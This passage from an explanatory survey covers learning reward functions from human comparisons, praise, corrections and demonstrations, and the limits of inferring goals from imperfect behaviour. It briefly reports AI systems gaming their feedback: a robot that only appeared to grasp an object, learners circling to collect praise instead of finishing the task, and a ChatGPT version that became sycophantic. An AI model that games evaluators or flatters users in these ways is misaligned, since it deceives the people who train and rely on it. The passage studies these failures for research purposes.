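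On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the official reward. A person's answers were between half as useful and just as useful as the simulated teacher's, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where people's answers were clearly better. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to move. The official reward function also included a bonus for staying upright, but this hand-written bonus helped less.

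The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of them. Training on people's answers usually worked about as well as training on the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated answers. The researchers suggest that the weaker results came from people making errors, contractors disagreeing on the same game, and answers arriving in bursts, which concentrated them on a narrow range of situations.

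In Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars, a system trained on people's comparisons earned a higher official score than a system trained on that score with the same kind of algorithm. An untrained system steers at random and almost never passes a car, so the official score gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards overtaking, so the system could learn from their comparisons long before it could pass anyone. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the result as superhuman.

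Many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' grid experiment made the mistake of rewarding whatever looked like progress, so their agents could collect points for quenching their thirst and never eat. One likely reason that rewarding apparent progress worked better in Enduro is that the contractors kept judging new clips as the driving changed. If the car had learned to hover just behind its rivals, the contractors, unlike a fixed formula, could have responded by starting to prefer clips in which it passed them.

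The opposite happened in Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. With human comparisons, the system never learned to clear the first level. With the simulated teacher's answers, it eventually did nearly as well as a system trained on the official score, so the learning algorithm was able to learn the game. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge. The simulated teacher avoided this problem because its answers were based directly on the reward for each clip.

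The researchers trained only one system per task on human answers, but averaged the results of three or five for the other methods, so small differences between people and the simulated teacher could be luck. They estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage, so making the system learn from fewer answers would have saved little money.

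### The backflip

The benchmark tasks tested whether comparisons could replace an existing reward function, but nobody had already written one for the backflip. Starting from a random policy, Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the move after about 900 comparisons. A person made these comparisons in less than an hour, spending about four seconds on each. In that time, the computer simulated about 70 hours of the robot's experience.

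The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes it. The function multiplies the speed at which the robot rolls backwards by a factor that grows with the robot's height, the effort in its joints and its backward speed. The robot trained on it flipped, but much less elegantly than the one that had learned from comparisons.

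This may be because the formula gives no explicit reward for landing upright or for a clean, repeatable movement. A programmer could add terms for these, but would first have to notice that they were missing, find ways to measure them, and decide how much weight to give each relative to the speed of the roll. A person comparing clips can choose the neater landing. If the robot then finds an ugly way to land, the person can discourage it in the next few comparisons without working out which measurement went wrong.

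Still, this was one trick with one hand-written reward formula, which a more patient programmer might have improved. The same team also made both attempts and judged the results. The team taught two other new behaviours in a similar way. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

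### What the teachers knew

The people who taught the benchmark tasks were mostly contractors who did not know the robots or the algorithm, though one of the researchers taught two of the robot tasks for lack of time. The contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task's goal, which for some tasks was close to a ranking rule. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right and, if the clips were roughly equal, the one in which it was higher. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

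The contractors did not have to discover what counted as good, because the researchers, who knew the official reward functions, had put the main points into words. The contractors did not know how to turn those words into numbers for each step, and the experiments show that they did not need to.

The researchers taught the new behaviours themselves. This is better evidence that people can teach a goal without having a formula for it, since no official reward existed to guide the instructions. But the teachers were experts in the method, knew what a backflip looks like, and could see everything that mattered in a clip of a second or two. The experiment therefore tested only the mildest kind of ignorance a teacher might have, where someone knows what they want but can't write it as a rule.

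One change to the robot tasks illustrates this limit. The official reward functions penalised using too much force in the joints. A person watching a video can't see those forces, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. This made for a fair experiment, but it also removed the part of the goal that the teachers could not have judged. Someone training a real robot may care a great deal about wear on its motors, and the teacher's comparisons alone would not prevent it unless the excessive force also looked bad. OpenAI acknowledged that the system could only be as good as its teacher's sense of what looked right, and mentioned a robot that learned to look as if it were grasping an object when it wasn't.

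### Human judgements in today's language models

Developers of language models use almost the same procedure, with written answers in place of clips. The policy is the language model, which has already learned to write by predicting large amounts of text. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model usually gives one score to each complete answer instead of adding up scores for separate steps, and the difference between the two scores goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as before. Reinforcement learning then makes answers with high scores more likely. Hopper had to discover the backflip by trial and error, but a language model can already produce many reasonable answers, and the training mainly changes which of them it gives.

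Developers can now fit a reward model to preferences from people or from another AI system, as *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes. The mathematics is the same either way, but a reward model that learns from an AI judge also learns that judge's errors. For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without preferences, because a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. For more open-ended work, a language model can score answers against a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even with automatic checks, someone still has to decide what to reward and by how much. For example, a check for correctness treats two correct proofs alike even if they differ in length and style.

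The leading companies combine these methods. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a broader aim of bringing the model's behaviour into line with a written constitution. Anthropic still hires workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. For the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data alongside examples of instructions and data for reinforcement learning. None of these documents gives the share of training that depends on human judgements.

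OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combined several such signals to train ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, it rated answers on criteria including whether they were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed its written rules for its models, and whether users liked them. The weight given to each rating shapes the model's final behaviour, so developers also act as teachers by setting these weights. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting how much the model flattered people. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

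## What does a teacher mean by "good", "bad" or a correction?

A thumbs-up usually reaches a learning system as a number, such as +1. The teacher may have meant that the result was worth having, that it will lead to success later, or that the system did better than usual. The algorithm's designer has to choose one of these meanings, and systems can learn different behaviour from the same feedback depending on that choice.

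Suppose the desk-tidying robot moves a mug from the edge of the desk to the middle, and its owner says "good". If "good" is a reward, the robot should try to collect as many rewards as it can. If it is a forecast of long-run success, the owner has already accounted for what happens next, so the robot only needs to pick the action with the best forecast at each moment. If it is a comment on the robot's current policy, it means the move was better than what the robot normally does.

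### Praise as a reward to collect

The simplest approach is to treat the teacher's signals as rewards in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 system that used +0.5 for approval, −0.5 for disapproval and 0 for silence. It learned useful behaviour when its trainer was consistent and did worse otherwise.

Even a consistent teacher can train a robot to go in circles. Suppose three steps bring the robot back to where it started, and the teacher marks them +1, +1 and −1. Each mark may be a sensible judgement, but the robot gains 1 per circuit. If finishing the task earns a single reward of 10, eleven circuits earn more, so a robot that has unlimited time and doesn't discount future rewards never finishes.

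Discounting helps only if it is steep. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling forever is worth (1 + 0.9 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.729), or about 4, so the robot takes the 10. With a factor of 0.99, circling is worth about 34, so the robot keeps circling. The teacher could break the loop by marking the last step −3, or by praising the first two steps less.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people create such loops. They asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden beside it. Participants watched 24 moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). On average, a six-step route along the path, through the garden and back to the start would earn a dog a total of +1.20, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants.

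When asked, 35 of the 39 participants said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. So most could see that such a trade would appeal to a dog, but they apparently did not think of their own feedback as something a dog would add up.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues had 540 people train learning algorithms in real time, over ten game days. Some algorithms maximised total feedback, while others treated praise as evidence that an action was the one the teacher wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path. They could reliably teach the evidence-based learners to enter the house, but the reward maximisers tended to stay outside, collecting praise for walking on the path. The researchers found no sign that people reduced their praise to stop this.

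A simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house and punished wrong turns successfully taught all the reward maximisers. People did worst with the algorithms that were best at maximising reward, because these were better at finding the loops. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child. However, the experiments used small grids and virtual learners, and a real dog might get tired of repeating a loop.

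People reduce their praise once a learner has mastered a task. In another experiment, a dog followed the path perfectly for seven game days and then walked the six-step loop. By then it earned an average of only 0.19 for the loop, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But people were still praising each correct step, and a learner that had been maximising reward from the start might never have reached seven perfect days.

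### Predicting the teacher's approval

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, avoided the problem by not adding up the feedback at all. Their system learns to predict the signal the trainer would give for each possible action, and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

Here Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted feedback for action a in situation s, and argmax picks the action with the highest prediction. The system ignores feedback it might get later, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer already takes an action's long-term effects into account. After the first two steps of the three-step loop, a robot would compare the step back, which has a predicted mark of −1, with a step towards the goal. If the predicted mark for the step towards the goal is positive, the robot takes that step and leaves the loop.

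In the original version, the prediction is a weighted sum of features that describe how an action changes the situation. Suppose the system predicts 0.2 for an action and the trainer gives it a 1. The error is 0.8, and the algorithm adjusts each weight in proportion to this error and to how much the weight's feature changed. It skips actions that get no response, since the trainer may have left the system to run.

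Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris, a game in which the player clears rows by fitting falling blocks together. By its third game, TAMER was clearing about 66 rows per game. Of the four other learning methods they listed, one cleared five rows at that stage and the others were still playing at random. A person's judgement gave TAMER a very fast start, but three of the other methods eventually did much better through long practice with the game's own score. They cleared between 3,183 and 586,103 rows after 1,500 to 5,000 games, while TAMER peaked at 66.

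TAMER also depends on the trainer judging the choice of action. In the first dog experiment, 16 of the 39 participants praised the dog whenever it stepped onto the path, even if it was walking away from the house. A system that predicted this feedback accurately would have little basis for choosing to go forwards rather than backwards.

Another approach treats each mark as uncertain evidence that an action was right. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, calculate the probability that an action is good as

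P(good) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

where C is the probability that any one mark is correct, and Δ is the number of good marks minus the number of bad ones for that action in that situation. They set C to 0.7. One good mark then gives a probability of 70%, and two give 84%. More praise makes the system more confident that the action is right, but there is no total for it to increase by going round in circles.

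The researchers combined these probabilities with ordinary learning from the score in Pac-Man. On one board, learners averaged 462 points with feedback from 26 people, 444 with feedback from a program that knew a winning strategy, and 426 without feedback. The program marked any departure from its own strategy as bad, whereas people could approve of several ways to win.

The same teachers were silent about 30% of the time, and silence could mean approval or disapproval. Cederborg and colleagues told some people that Pac-Man would take silence as approval and others that it would take silence as disapproval. How useful the feedback was depended both on these instructions and on how the algorithm interpreted the silence.

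### Comparing an action with the learner's usual behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that a trainer's response to an action depends partly on what the learner usually does. TAMER assumes that it depends only on the situation and the action. The researchers asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Each dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

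People therefore saw the same first step in the third round, and rated it on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had done badly before, −18.3 if it had done alright and −10.8 if it had done well. On average, people rated the step positively only when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with a quantity called the advantage:

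A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

π is the learner's current policy. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, and V^π(s) is the expected return if it follows its policy from s onward. The advantage is how much better or worse an action is than what the learner would normally do.

Suppose a mug is near the edge of the desk. Leaving it there has an expected return of 2, moving it to the middle 5, and putting it on the shelf 10. If the robot almost always leaves the mug, moving it to the middle has an advantage of 5 − 2 = 3, and the owner is pleased. Once the robot almost always uses the shelf, moving the mug to the middle has an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5, and the owner objects. Using the shelf now has an advantage of about 10 − 10 = 0, so the owner praises it less.

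Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), changes the policy directly instead of first learning to predict the feedback:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ stands for the policy's adjustable settings, α for the size of each adjustment, and f for the teacher's feedback. π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change the settings to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the fact that common actions come up, and get feedback, more often. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the algorithm converges on a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might still be better.

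The researchers tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Because people take a moment to react, the algorithm applied each signal to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier, and less strongly to the actions before that. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer had built up from parts.

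Praise could also make TAMER unlearn a behavior. The trainer first gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw the ball, so TAMER learned to predict a large signal for staying still. A single reward later on was smaller than predicted, which lowered the prediction for staying still below that for moving forward, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any praise for staying still makes it more likely. However, the trainer in these trials was one of the researchers and knew how to give the kind of feedback that COACH is designed for.

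Ordinary people's feedback only partly fits the advantage model. When a dog that had always taken the "alright" route took it again, its advantage was about zero, yet people gave it −18.3. People who watched a dog behave perfectly for a week also kept praising it, though its advantage should have fallen to zero. They seem to judge behaviour against both what the dog did before and a fixed standard of what is right.

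Teachers sometimes use feedback to suggest what the learner should do next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people train a simulated robot to bake a cake. Participants could mark the whole scene or a particular object as good or bad, and the instructions described these marks as feedback. Yet 15 of them rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf. The robot had done nothing with these objects, so the researchers concluded that people were telling it what to pick up next. About 70% of all marks were positive, and several participants said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. An algorithm that applies every mark to the last action would wrongly treat hints and encouragement as judgements of that action.

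### What a comparison expresses

The same ambiguity affects comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person prefers one clip, but it does not specify what the scores measure. Christiano and colleagues used the total reward within each clip, thereby assuming that people judge only what happens on screen. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) set out two alternatives in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*.

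People might instead judge the quality of the decisions. A clip's score is then the sum of its actions' advantages, assuming that the system acts perfectly after each one. The best action has an advantage of zero and worse actions have negative advantages, so the better clip is the one with less regret. Dandekar and colleagues propose that people might judge decisions by what they believe this particular system can do, which replaces the perfect policy with the one the person imagines the system following.

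For example, suppose one clip shows a car turning onto a short road along a cliff, and the other shows it turning onto a longer road inland. Both clips end before the car gets anywhere. Arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the inland road is worth 8, and going over the cliff costs 100. The table shows how a person would score the two turns if they thought the inland road was safe. (Both clips start at the same junction, so the baseline in the advantage formula cancels out.)

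| What the person judges | Cliff road | Inland road | Chance of preferring the cliff road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| The decision, if the car then drives perfectly | 10 | 8 | 88% |
| The decision, if the car has a 5% chance of going over the cliff | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 | 8 | 3% |

A person who trusts the car too much would therefore teach it to take a road it can't handle, even though their goal and reasoning are sound.

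Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs of this kind affect real choices by showing people 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair showed faster driving and the other showed more caution. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks and balanced the groups.

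Participants who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from participants who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The study shows that beliefs about a system can shift preferences, but it doesn't show what people assume about a system before they have seen anything.

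Training does not always go best when the teacher has accurate beliefs about the system. In a simulated grid world with cliffs, systems that took random actions 30% or 50% of the time did slightly better when the simulated teacher knew this than when it expected perfect behaviour. But systems that took random actions 10% of the time did better when the teacher expected perfect behaviour, with an average return of 3.11 compared with 1.47. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing teachers representative footage of the current system. They warn that developers could also select footage to steer people towards the answers the developers want.

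### Pushing the arm and taking the controls

A physical correction seems clearer than a mark or a comparison, because it shows the robot what to do instead. Suppose the robot plans to carry a mug past a laptop at a distance of 5 cm, and its owner pushes the arm so that it passes at 20 cm. A simple learning rule assumes that the new path is better and changes the weights of the reward function accordingly:

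new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

The push increased the arm's distance from the laptop by 15 cm, so the robot gives that distance more weight. But if the push also happened to lift the arm by 10 cm, the robot gives height more weight too and starts carrying mugs too high, because the rule treats every effect of the push as deliberate. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, note that methods for learning goals from demonstrations, comparisons or corrections generally assume that people act almost optimally.

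When someone takes over the controls, their actions show one way to continue, and the timing shows when they stopped trusting the system. The timing depends on their beliefs, as comparisons do, so a nervous supervisor might grab the wheel of a car that was about to brake anyway.

If the person is skilled, the robot can learn a lot by copying them. But a remote operator with clumsy controls might need three attempts to pick up a mug, and a robot that copied the operator would learn to fumble. The same operator may still be good at noticing when the robot is about to knock the mug over. The designers could therefore ignore the operator's movements and give a reward of −1 for the step just before each takeover and 0 for every other step. Ordinary reinforcement learning would then train the robot to avoid takeovers, and the robot could find a better way to pick up the mug than the operator's.

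With this approach, a robot can avoid human takeovers by standing still, so it also needs some reward for doing the task. Zhang and colleagues describe a method, tested on Atari games, in which a person blocks catastrophic actions. The system treats each block as negative feedback and also learns from an existing reward function.

### Acting normally or acting to teach

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in *Showing versus doing* that people systematically change how they do a task when they are trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan call people literal if they just try to do the task well, and pedagogic if they choose informative actions. A robot can interpret what it sees by assuming that the person is either literal or pedagogic.

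For example, suppose a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass, and considers both possibilities equally likely. It then sees someone take the pavement. A literal person would always take the pavement if the grass was forbidden, and half the time if it was allowed and both routes were equally good. The probability that the grass is forbidden is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%. A pedagogic person would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that assumes it is being taught concludes that the grass is certainly forbidden. If the person was just walking home, the robot should be only about 67% confident.

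Milli and Dragan proved that expecting a literal person to teach is always at least as bad as taking a pedagogic person literally. Their proof starts from the definition of a pedagogic person, who does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. A literal robot is also the best possible partner for a literal person, so a robot that expects teaching can't do better with that person.

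They then tested both kinds of robot on demonstrations by 60 people, who moved through grids in which some colours of tile were safe and others cost points. The robots had to work out which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, a robot that expected teaching did worse with literal people than a literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot did at least as well as the robot that expected teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the literal model described the behaviour of 30% of the people trying to teach better than the pedagogic model did. This did not account for the whole gap, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

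These results concern demonstrations, so they do not mean that a robot should treat praise literally as a reward. Someone crossing the grass may just want to get home, but people usually praise a robot to influence it. The proof also assumes that people who try to teach a literal robot do at least as well as people who don't try. Most people who trained reward-maximising dogs kept giving rewards that encouraged the dogs to stay out of the house, even though they had ten game days to adapt their teaching.

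## Can the teacher's goal be recovered from imperfect signals?

People's actions depend on what they want and how well they pursue it, but an observer sees only the actions. If a desk's owner leaves a mug near the edge every evening, they may like it there, be too tired to move it, or never have thought about it. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour, requires an assumption about how goals and actions are linked, and different assumptions lead to different conclusions about what the owner wants.

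### One behaviour, three explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's skills, habits and biases:

policy = p(R)

Here p is the planner and R is the reward function. The observer must infer both from the policy. To make this as easy as possible, Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

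Suppose the owner always puts receipts in a drawer and never in the shredder. At least three explanations fit:

| How the owner chooses | What the owner wants | What a machine pursuing that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | Filing is worth 1, shredding 0 | File the receipts |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | Filing is worth −1, shredding 0 | Shred the receipts |
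| Files receipts by a fixed rule, whatever the rewards | Both are worth 0 | Either |

All three explanations predict the owner's behaviour perfectly. The third type works for any reward function, because a planner can follow a fixed rule regardless of the reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goal.

Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function consistent with its evidence. Watching the owner in new environments doesn't necessarily help, because an owner who wants one thing and always fails will still behave just like an owner who wants the opposite and succeeds.

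### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

An owner who perfectly frustrates their own wishes seems absurd, so it is natural to prefer simpler explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of its planner and reward function. Their argument has three steps.

First, a program that describes any fitting pair of planner and reward function can also produce the policy, with one more instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Second, a few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. For the first one, the code gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to everything else. These three explanations are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.

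Third, a sensible explanation of a person's behavior probably needs more information than the policy contains, because it has to separate wishes from mistakes. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of their behavior would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake.

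The third step is a conjecture, and one objection is that the shortest program for human behaviour may itself work through goals and biases. The sensible explanation might then be as short as the others. But simplicity still would not distinguish it from an explanation in which the person wants the opposite and chooses the worst actions for getting it, because converting one into the other takes only two minus signs.

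Ruling out the mirror image requires a belief that observation alone can't supply, about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a normative assumption. For example, most people would assume that someone who drops a mug and swears did not want to drop it. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody has made a mistake. But in a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

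### A complete record of what someone would do

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano imagines having a computer with unlimited processing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is to use these to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the easy version because it removes every practical obstacle, but considers it still wide open.

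The table would let a machine copy the person exactly. A copy of a surgeon would operate as well as the surgeon, but it would make the same slips. To do better, the machine has to identify which of the surgeon's movements are slips. Developers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that doesn't help, because a perfectly accurate model predicts the slips too. Christiano therefore considered the model of human error "the main affair", and he doubted that writing one would be easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

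He accepted that simple models of error work in narrow domains such as driving, where people mostly take sensible routes and their occasional errors look random. But he did not expect such a model to work for someone designing a city or running a company, where it is much less clear what a perfect decision would be.

### Ambiguity that does no harm

A system does not always need to find the true reward function. If every function that fits the evidence leads to the same behaviour, any of them will do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows when this is true for several kinds of evidence.

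One harmless change to a reward function is called potential shaping:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

γ is the discount factor, and Φ gives each situation a number. Suppose Φ is 1,000 when a mug is on the shelf and 0 when it is on the desk, and γ is 0.9. Moving the mug to the shelf then earns an extra 900, each further step it stays there costs 100, and moving it back costs 1,000. If the mug starts on the desk, a round trip adds 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. Leaving it on the shelf for good adds 900 − 100 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is also 0. The additions always cancel out, so behaviour can't reveal whether they are part of the owner's reward function, and a machine doesn't need to know.

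Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons would determine the reward for every step that can happen, if the teacher can compare clips of any length, including empty ones, and makes errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The result depends on those errors, because how often the teacher picks the worse clip shows how close the two are in value.

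A teacher who never made errors would reveal only how they rank the outcomes, which is not enough for a robot to choose correctly when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 8 and 0, and the robot can either take the middle one for certain or toss a coin between the other two. The coin toss is worth 5 on average, so the robot should take the middle outcome. If the values are 10, 2 and 0, the ranking is the same, but the robot should toss the coin.

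Ambiguity about the reward function can be harmless in one environment but harmful in another. Suppose a robot's gripper drops the mug on half of its attempts to put it on the shelf, and an attempt is worth 4 on average. Demonstrations with this gripper would look the same whether a success is worth 10 and a drop −2, or the other way round. With a new gripper that succeeds 90% of the time, an attempt is worth 8.8 under the first reward function and −0.8 under the second. A teacher could resolve this ambiguity by comparing a clip of a success with a clip of a drop, but no clip can show an event that never happens in training. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) therefore selects comparisons and demonstrations from several environments to narrow down the reward function.

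But these results do not answer Mindermann and Armstrong's argument, because they all assume a known planner. A goal and its opposite rank all policies in reverse order, so mistaking one for the other is harmful. The assumption that teachers usually choose the better option rules out the opposite goal.

### What stated judgements add

This assumption is easier to defend for judgements than for ordinary behaviour. An owner who points at one of two clips and calls it better is using a word that expresses approval, while an owner who leaves a mug near the edge communicates nothing by it. If someone consistently called the worse clip "better", listeners would conclude that the speaker had misunderstood the word, not that the speaker wanted bad outcomes. Taking people at their word is still a normative assumption, but everyone relies on it in conversation, and it is enough to rule out the perfectly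 self-defeating teacher.

Asking the person questions doesn't show which of their sincere judgements are mistaken. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. Christiano's imaginary table already includes the person's answer to every possible question, so asking questions doesn't solve his problem either. If the owner praises a clear desk in the morning and complains in the afternoon that the receipts are hard to find, someone still has to decide how much weight each verdict deserves. A follow-up question will often be enough for a bounded task like this one, but it is much less likely to be enough for a question such as how to trade off one's own welfare against other people's.

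### Learning the mistakes along with the goal

Another option is to learn people's biases and goals together, making only the assumptions needed for learning to begin. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested this with simulated people on small grids. Some were over- or underconfident that their actions would succeed, some did not look far ahead, and some gave too much weight to immediate rewards. A single neural network modeled a person's planning on all the grids, on the assumption that a person makes the same kinds of mistakes in similar situations.

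The researchers then added one of two assumptions. In one version, they assumed that people were close to rational, so they first trained the network to plan perfectly and then let it adjust to the observed behaviour. In the other, they gave the system the true reward functions for half of the grids. It could learn people's biases from those grids and use what it learned to infer the rewards for the rest.

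Rohin Shah, the first author, described the results in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Without either further assumption, a machine that pursued the inferred goals earned about zero reward on average, the same as it would have earned by pursuing random goals. Either assumption worked only slightly better than treating people as perfectly rational or as rational with random errors, and only when the rival methods had to use the same kind of imperfect neural network for planning. Shah had expected the known reward functions to help much more than the assumption of near-rationality, but on average they helped only a little more.

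The impossibility argument does not rule out learning about people's biases, but doing so requires information beyond their behaviour. Researchers can collect some of it by giving people a task with a known goal and recording their mistakes. For example, the experts in Booth and colleagues' grid experiment knew the goal, so their errors in writing reward functions were easy to identify. But people may make different mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

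### When the model of the teacher is wrong

Most systems use a much simpler model, in which people choose better options more often and their errors are random. This model treats systematic mistakes as preferences. In an essay, Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with a simulated person called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a system that assumes only random errors assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. If the system allows for her giving too much weight to immediate costs, that probability never becomes high.

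A system can predict a person's actions well and still be wrong about their goal. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that concludes this person enjoys boring tasks would correctly predict 99% of their actions.

A system can also be wrong about what options people had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages and buys the flashy one. A robot that doesn't realise this wrongly infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the best feedback the person could give for the worst, and updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward function.

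*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm from biases with the harm from misunderstanding them. In simulations, some biases made it easier to infer the reward function and others made it harder, as long as the system had a correct model of the bias. These differences were small compared with the harm from wrongly treating a person's errors as random. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A system that models the person as having seen both will overestimate how much they value the small reward.

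No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model lets a system infer a nearly correct goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found reasons for both pessimism and optimism. They proved that in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function. But their proof uses a contrived case in which the person's behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the system happened to record.

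They also proved that if behaviour responds smoothly to rewards, the average error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, this condition means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Many natural biases seem to meet the condition, though the researchers found a simple navigation task that violates it.

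Their experiments supported the optimistic result. In one, ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gradually shifted the system's model of people from near-perfect play towards the imitation. As the model improved, so did the system's estimate of where the players were trying to land.

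Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and measure error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. If all the rewards are tiny, two functions can be very close by that measure but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is 0 when two functions rank all policies the same way and 0.5 when the functions are almost unrelated. They proved that if the system is even slightly wrong about a person's discount factor, or about how actions affect the world, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

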